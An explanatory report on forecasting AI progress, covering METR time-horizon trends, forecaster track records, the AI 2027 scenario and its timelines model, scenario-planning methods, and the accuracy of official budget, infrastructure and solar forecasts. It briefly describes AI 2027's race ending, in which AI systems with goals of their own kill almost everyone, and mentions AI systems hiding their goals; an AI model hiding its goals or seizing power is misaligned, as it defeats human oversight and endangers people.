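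### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Extending a straight line on METR's chart also assumes that each doubling of task length is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

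This could explain some of the rapid progress in 2023 and 2024, when the leading models were moving through the easy range, but not the progress since March 2025, because the best model had already passed 30 minutes by then.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units like degrees Celsius. A rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Without such units, whether AI progress looks exponential depends on what one chooses to measure. This is a good reason not to say AI becomes "twice as capable" every 3.6 months. It is a weaker objection to forecasting the time horizon itself, since a forecaster can predict when models will complete half of all 167-hour tasks of a given kind without claiming that ability has a natural unit.

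### Test tasks and ordinary work

The kind of task matters more than the units. Witkin lists several differences between METR's tasks and real work, all drawn from METR's own paper. A program can score the answers, so the tasks leave little room for value judgements. Models do not have to coordinate or compete with anyone, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a mistake or require models to economise on a limited resource.

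METR's November update included more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

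Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, which is a reason to expect uneven progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

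In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with the companies' own records of agents at work. He finds that the benchmark figures at 80% success are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap may arise because METR times skilled newcomers. An engineer who already knows a program can be up to ten times faster, so the same job counts as much shorter inside a company.

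A constant gap would only cause a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that METR's doubling time is too short for ordinary research work. The later dates in the table above would then be less relevant to such work than the earlier ones. The companies' records are hard to interpret because researchers sometimes give agents vague or impossible tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figures for this and still found a very large gap, so it would be unwise to use METR's horizons to forecast what an agent can do unaided in a company.

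### Trends in compute, spending and data

Forecasters could check whether the world had enough solar panel factories and buyers to sustain the trend. The equivalent inputs for AI are computing power, money, data and researchers' ideas.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been using a rapidly growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The argument is reasonable, but METR's November figure still amounts to time horizons growing about tenfold a year.

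Part of the explanation may be that AI now contributes to its own development. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

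Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no sign of a major shortage of computing power, data or new methods over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it supports extending the trend no further than the working month in the table, and that far only at the faster rate.

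### Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and company leaders

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

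Many of these forecasts come from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined it in August 2025. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
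|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above all three groups' averages | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

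The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older rate, so he often chose a number halfway between. He also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% like one from 10% to 12%, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will expect slow progress just before scores start to climb quickly.

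Some forecasts were not too cautious. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd's prediction that frontier AI revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

These results show which way the forecasts erred more clearly than they show which forecasters did best. Todd had argued in March 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, so the finding that others expected progress to be too slow helps his case, although he also publishes his own misses. The errors are also related, because one unexpectedly fast year makes forecasts on every benchmark too low. Ten misses from such a year are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than ten misses from different decades would be.

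### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's predictions are useful because she explained how she reached them. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up in progress and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided these numbers were much too conservative. She guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks METR uses, if anyone could still measure times that long.

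METR's November figures seem to fit her first forecast better than her correction. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours would become about 35 by the end of December, above her January median but within her range. The revised forecast could still be right for the original tasks, since the new ones are harder. But she had warned that the 12-hour estimate was very noisy, and she still changed her forecast a lot within weeks of it.

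Her estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 changed less. She had put it at 10% in January. Other forecasters later told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right. She wrote that, for the first time, she could see no solid trend that ruled out full automation by then.

Others at METR were also surprised to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to TheZvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

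### Whether forecasters trusted the curves too much or too little

Most of the large forecasting errors since early 2025 came from doubting that a trend would continue. Todd's forecast fell between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. The researchers who expected AI to solve a famous problem only in 2054 were evidently not extrapolating from any recent measure of progress in mathematics.

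Forecasters also had to choose which curve to extrapolate. On METR's original tasks, a time horizon of five hours in January 2026 would grow over a year to about 18 hours at the doubling time since 2019, 23 hours at the one since 2023, and 51 hours at the one since 2024. The slowest curve has already proved too low and the fastest will probably prove too high, though both judgements are provisional because the tasks have changed. Nobody could have known in advance that the middle curve would come closest. The first hint of a speed-up had rested on only six data points, so Todd's compromise, though it failed, was sensible given the evidence he had.

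Forecasters would have done better to give a wide range around the recent trend than to assume a return to the old trend. Farmer and Lafond's model, which starts from the latest value, supports this approach.

None of this tests the boldest extrapolation now in circulation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, after METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That forecast assumes that progress will keep accelerating as better AI speeds up the research that produces it. The evidence for the acceleration covers about one year at one company, and the public cannot see most of it. Cotra has called for far more concrete evidence. Until companies publish it, the success of ordinary trend lines since 2025 is a poor reason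 to accept such a forecast.

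## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Ajeya Cotra estimated the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. A scenario planner would more likely have described such a year in detail without assigning it a probability.

In *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz advised planners not to assign probabilities to scenarios, because managers would be tempted to take only the most likely one seriously. That scenario is usually the official future, which the exercise was meant to question. He also thought it made no sense to compare the probability of an event in one scenario with that of an event in another, because the scenarios rest on different assumptions.

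Planners add that some situations are too new to be given probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of thousands of similar houses, but no comparable records exist for societies that build AI more capable than people. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, calling the first case "risk" and the second "uncertainty". Without comparable cases, a probability such as 15% is a guess that readers may mistake for a measurement.

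The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, considered giving likelihoods for the AI scenarios it wrote for policymakers in 2024 and 2025, but chose not to. It wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it, rather than about which one was most probable.

### Weights that nobody states

Forecasters reply that every plan already involves assumptions about how likely different futures are. The hospital board never gave Full Wards a probability, but its flexible lease made sense on average only if that scenario was not too likely. Because the board stated no probability, a director who privately thought the chance was 80% had no figure to dispute, and nobody can check later whether the board judged the chance well.

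CFG's scenario set also contains implicit probabilities. Its team used morphological analysis to combine nine yes-or-no factors, then discarded any of the 512 combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Calling a future implausible is close to giving it a probability of zero. For example, the team ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without AI that can greatly speed up AI research, which removed a quarter of the combinations.

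The team also estimated AI's score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a METR collection of research tasks. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same as CFG's figure for its fastest scenario. Readers who took the middle of the set as the best guess would have expected slower progress than the Metaculus forecasters did.

Climate researchers argued in 2001 over whether scenarios should carry probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities, and then projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that users would assign their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the experts had. For instance, a reader who treats every temperature in that range as equally likely gives warming above 3.5°C a chance of just over half. Arnulf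 Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities from the natural sciences do not apply to social choices.

Forecasters can partly address the problem of novelty by checking a forecaster's calibration over many questions, since nobody can check a single 15% forecast. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments, found that some people are well calibrated even on political events that had never happened before, but most of the questions covered a year or less. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in their review for RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that forecasters of AGI have too few resolved forecasts to test their calibration.

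A rough probability is often enough to decide whether to prepare for a scenario. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage, it pays on average whenever the scenario's probability is above 10%. Officials who disagree about whether the probability is 20% or 60% can still agree to prepare.

### The conjunction fallacy

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%.

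Adding a detail cannot make a story more probable, because whenever the longer story happens, the shorter one happens too. But details often make a story more believable, especially when they supply a cause. Judging the longer story more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the main experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In the most famous one, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When asked which of two statements was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller."

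Professionals made a similar error about the future. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion, because the invasion gave the analysts a reason to expect the suspension.

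The wording of a question affects the estimates people give. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When people were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. A scenario team could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures each step happens.

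Assigning probabilities after writing the scenarios is risky. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios for countries such as Canada. The specialists found so many of them plausible that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. It is safer to assign probabilities first, make them add up to 100%, and then see whether the scenarios provide a good reason to change them.

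### How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to offer one detailed scenario as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027. Its AI systems then develop better successors, which far exceed human ability by the end of the year. China steals one of the models, which intensifies its race with the United States. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down and switches to a safer design.

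Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 people. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They hoped that making concrete claims would help them notice questions they had missed and let readers judge later who had been right.

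Kokotajlo had some reason for confidence in the format. In August 2021 he published a scenario that anticipated broad export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as close to a garbled but reasonable history of the next four years. That is impressive, but it is only one success, and Kokotajlo became well known partly because of it.

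In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says the team responded to the conjunction problem by trying to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail, knowing that many details would be wrong. For example, they had to give the AI systems specific goals, and Lifland recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. The whole story can't be more likely than that one detail, so by his estimate its probability is at most 20%.

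A scenario built from the most likely event at every step would be unusually calm. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out, but there is a 67% chance that at least one such event happens over three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have included too few surprises.

The team thought the race ending was more likely, but wrote the second ending partly because they worried that readers would take a single ending as a sign of certainty. They also wanted to show what success might look like. They tried to write an ending in which countries slowed down for much longer, but could not make the politics believable.

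### What 2027 meant

The year in the title was the authors' most likely year for AGI, not the year by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread over later years or never. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, the median.

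When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode (the most likely year) with the new medians. The group complained, but it had put a single year in its title and had not reported its old medians very prominently.

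The dates soon changed again when Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The forecasters at FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress from the start, observed that the authors had moved towards their position in 2025 and then moved sharply back.

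### The dispute over the timelines model

*AI 2027* came with a mathematical model of when AI would match the best programmers. One version gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

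The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start, so the forecast depends oddly little on how capable AI is today. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches a working month of 167 hours after about 28 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, adds only 11 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change would add 44 months.

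The blogger titotal criticised this curve in detail, arguing that the evidence did not justify it and that the original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure. There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, since an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. But that does not establish when the curve should bend or how sharply. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team changed the model in response to some of titotal's points, and credits another critic, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier. Lifland still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

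Lifland also explains that the team finished the timelines model late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. The team used the model mostly to explain its reasoning and did not derive the date from it. The model's flaws therefore damaged the story less than they might seem to, but readers also had less reason to treat the date as the result of a calculation.

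Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on time horizons and added two alternatives. They preferred the one based on coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. It would therefore take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which points to about May 2028. All three assumptions are uncertain, but they are easier to question than the shape of a curve that reaches infinity.

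### How the predictions have held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concludes that the measured quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a prediction of 85%. The leading American companies were much more closely matched than in the scenario.

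The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The mean across individual predictions was 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category. That choice is defensible, but the group was grading its own predictions. Second Thoughts discussed an especially low grade, for how much AI was speeding up research. An *AI 2027* author replied that it was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level. An outsider runs an *AI 2027 Tracker* with evidence for and against each prediction, so readers can check the group's grades.

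By August the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the predictions for early 2026, when coding automation takes off in the story, had been very accurate. The mid-2026 predictions were less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort and American companies were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain.

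After METR's investigation at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without help from AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

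Naam, using records of real work at OpenAI and Google, found instead that the task lengths projected in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long. The scenario can be ahead of schedule on research speedup and far behind on task length because speeding up research is different from doing long tasks alone. The measures for grading a forecast need to be chosen in advance, or supporters and critics will each pick the one that suits them.

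Even so, these grades give the story an advantage over most scenario sets, which contain little that critics can score. The grades do not yet test the story's most important claims, since correct revenue forecasts are weak evidence of whether AI systems will hide their goals.

The November update also gave some support to Schwartz's worry about favourites. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that superintelligence might arrive in 2027 but worried that people were treating this as the baseline. He advised making plans that would hold up whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

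### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a wish list rather than another prediction. It starts in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, but the American government makes only good choices. Everyone else behaves as they plausibly would, which includes trying to cheat. The United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect, and the story follows the results year by year until 2040.

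Plan A is meant to show what good policy could achieve and to give voters something to compare with politicians' proposals, so it would be unfair to reject it because America is unlikely to act so wisely. Readers should be more demanding about its claims of what would happen after the good choices were made. For example, the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors could find only 80%, the agreement might fail even with perfect leaders.

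A scenario that describes a preferred future doesn't need an overall probability, but its causal claims still need probabilities. Plan A, for example, stipulates America's decisions but has to forecast China's response.

### Question clusters

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with probabilities in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They accept that nobody can forecast a complicated world twenty years away, so planners write several scenarios and attach to each a cluster of questions that will have clear answers within months or a few years. Forecasters give probabilities for the answers, and these probabilities show early on which scenario the world is moving towards.

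Suppose a government has a fast and a slow scenario for AI and gives the fast one a 30% chance. It asks whether AI will complete a certain month-long engineering project by the end of next year. A yes has an 80% chance in the fast scenario and a 20% chance in the slow one. If the answer is yes, the chance of the fast scenario rises to:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The probability of the fast scenario is 63% if the answer is yes and falls to 10% if it is no. The government can also revise the probability before the answer is known. If good forecasters put the chance of a yes at 60%, the probability of the fast scenario rises to about 42%, the average of 63% and 10% weighted by that forecast.

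These questions improve on ordinary signposts because each comes with a forecast and a stated effect on the odds. A question whose answer is equally likely in both scenarios doesn't help distinguish them. Overlap between questions is a less obvious problem. A second, independent yes of the same strength would raise the probability of the fast scenario from 63% to 87%, but a yes on a second test of nearly the same skill should hardly change it.

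Forecasters of AI already do something similar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of short-range questions that helps track an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to rapid progress. AI Futures Project reports that respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the actual score was 81%, but underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Someone still has to judge how strongly each answer favours a scenario, and that judgement has no track record until it is known how the scenarios turned out.

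### Conditional forecasts

Even a well-calibrated probability may not help someone choose a policy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions about how a forecast would differ under different policies.

Suppose forecasters give a serious theft of an American AI model a 20% chance. Asked separately, they say 12% if Congress passes a security law and 22% if it does not, and they give the law a 20% chance of passing. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 22% = 20%. The ten-point difference between the two conditional forecasts is more useful to Congress than the overall 20% chance of theft.

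That difference may not be the effect of the law. Congress might pass the law only after a near miss. Its passage would then also be a sign of greater danger, and the forecast with the law could be higher than the one without it even if the law worked. The question should therefore keep other circumstances the same, for example by supposing that a single deciding vote passes or defeats the law. It is also impossible to score both forecasts, because if the law fails, the 12% forecast can't be checked against what happens.

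In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecast conditional by saying that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. This separates what the technology allows from what governments will permit. If developers deliberately slowed down, capabilities that arrived late would not count against the forecast, so the group should say how large a slowdown would void it.

### RAND's advice

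Sarma and colleagues partly agree with the scenario planners. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of preparing for a single date. They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. But they think some forecasting inputs, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value.

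One argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that estimates depend heavily on definitions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Even when the definition is fixed, people with similar training who look at the same data disagree. A scenario can avoid some of this confusion by describing what AI does at each stage.

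Governments that follow this advice still need rough probabilities to set their budgets. The review's range of futures is also incomplete. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and although they consider AI stagnation plausible, they do not develop a scenario for it.

The researchers disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the primary drafting, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The models sometimes invented papers or misattributed quotations, so each co-author reviewed every reference. The researchers saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion, but acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. That possibility deserves attention because the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

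Its most practical proposal is to agree on triggers for changing plans. Governments would revise their slower scenarios if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research. Officials would also need to decide in advance whose measurements to use, because Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI could do only about 16 minutes of real work at an 80% success rate, far less than METR's time horizons suggest.

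## How accurate official forecasts have been outside AI

RAND's call for independent forecasting institutions makes most sense if official forecasts tend to favour the people who publish them, as critical researchers suspect. Government budgets, large construction projects and solar power offer a good test, because researchers have compared many official forecasts in these fields with outcomes. Budget and project forecasters mostly erred in the direction that helped their plans. Official solar power projections were far too low for years, but it is much less clear that anyone benefited.

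### Budgets and economic growth

A finance ministry that expects strong growth also expects high tax revenue, so it has less reason to raise taxes or cut spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. The table shows how over-optimistic the forecasts were on average.

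| Years ahead | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Growth rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

American and British government forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by about 3% of GDP. The two countries' actual deficits were roughly that size, so both governments were in effect repeatedly predicting that the deficit would be gone in three years.

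Much of the budget error came from errors in the growth forecasts. When growth fell one percentage point short, the budget balance was typically about half a point worse than expected. On that basis, the growth error at three years would account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point budget error.

Forecasters were most optimistic when the economy was far from its trend. They expected booms to last and slumps to end quickly. For each percentage point that GDP was above trend, forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by a further 0.29% of GDP. In countries bound by the euro area's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits deficits to 3% of GDP, the figure was 0.54%.

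A rule meant to enforce budget discipline may therefore have led governments to make their forecasts more optimistic instead of reducing their deficits. Frankel's later *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most euro countries forecast deficits below 3% every year until the crisis of 2010, even when their actual deficits were above that limit. If the forecasts had honestly reflected uncertainty, at least some of them would have exceeded the limit.

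Canada's government forecast deficits that were too small in the late 1980s and early 1990s. From 1994 to 2004 its deficit forecasts were too large, possibly because it had promised a balanced budget and did not want to miss its target. Natural optimism cannot easily explain this reversal.

However, Frankel's averages probably exaggerate the normal bias, because many of the European three-year forecasts cover only 2001 to 2009, and almost no forecaster foresaw the financial crisis at the end of that period. Comparing official and private forecasts for the same years avoids this problem. In one study that Frankel cites, the Japanese government's growth forecasts 16 months ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points and significantly less accurate than private ones.

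### Railways, roads and dams

Promoters of a railway have to convince a government that it will be cheap enough and attract enough traffic to be worth building. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares estimated and final construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion in total. The estimates are those available when the decision to build was made.

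Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. It was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester extended the research to 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams. Railways carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast in their first year or so, while forecasts for roads and bridges were fairly accurate on average. Only 327 of the projects had both cost and benefit figures.

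Traffic forecasts show the difference between a biased forecast and an inaccurate one. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), rail passenger numbers were on average 51% below forecast, while road traffic was 9.5% above. Forecasters overestimated road traffic about as often as they underestimated it, but half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%. The rail figure depends partly on whether researchers include outliers. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013) gives a shortfall of 51% without them and 40% with them.

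Project promoters object that the cost estimate made at the time of the decision to build is too early to be a fair baseline, because designs change. For example, planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line later added safer crossings and better pavements. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that legislators have only the early estimate when they vote, and that promoters often leave out safety costs to win approval. The early estimate is the right baseline for judging the information legislators had, but it doesn't distinguish costs that someone hid from improvements that people later decided they wanted.

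### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual additions of solar capacity fell to 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

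A simple trend did much better over that period. In 2019 the IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* considered what would happen if annual additions kept growing by 27% a year, as they had for five years, and doubted that they could. Growth at that rate from the 97 GW added in 2017 gives 656 GW in 2025, only 8% above the actual figure.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and write in pv magazine that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated solar power. They are not neutral, since their own models give solar a much larger role than the IEA's do, but anyone can check the installation figures.

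In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes a recurring error in which each new edition of the projections started from the latest, higher figure and continued as a nearly flat line.

The 27% trend has since weakened. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW in 2025* reports that additions grew by only 12% that year, according to an industry body whose count is slightly higher. The same body expects a temporary contraction in 2026. In *Predicting Solar*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux estimates about 515 GW for 2026, partly because Chinese developers had rushed to finish projects before a change in prices. The 27% trend would give 833 GW. The IEA was right that such growth could not continue indefinitely, but yearly additions grew more than sixfold before growth at that rate stopped.

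### Four causes of error

An official forecast can be wrong for at least four reasons that look alike in a table of errors.

| Cause | How the error arises | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Forecasters believe too readily that plans will succeed | Their private estimates match the published ones |
| Deliberate misstatement | Forecasters publish figures they do not believe | Private estimates differ, or errors grow with the reward |
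| Conservative modelling | A model limits growth or assumes a return to normal | Forecasters with opposite interests make the same error |
| Current-policy projection | The forecaster assumes that governments adopt nothing new | The error shrinks when the model includes later policies |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that lying best explained the cost overruns. They argued that random mistakes would have made some cost forecasts too high as well as others too low, and that merely optimistic forecasters would have learned from 70 years of overruns. They also relied on interviews by Martin Wachs in which American planners admitted they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered cost forecasts and raised passenger forecasts for an elected official who wanted a project to start.

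The interviews are good evidence that some planners lied, though Wachs thought most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof. The argument about learning is weaker, because a profession can keep making honest mistakes for a long time. A railway may take ten years to open, and the planner may have changed jobs by then.

Choosing projects with low estimates can also produce overruns, even when the estimates are unbiased, as Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge. Suppose three cities each propose a railway that would really cost $1 billion, and their honest estimates are $0.8 billion, $1 billion and $1.2 billion. If the government funds the cheapest proposal, that railway will cost 25% more than estimated, even though the three estimates were right on average.

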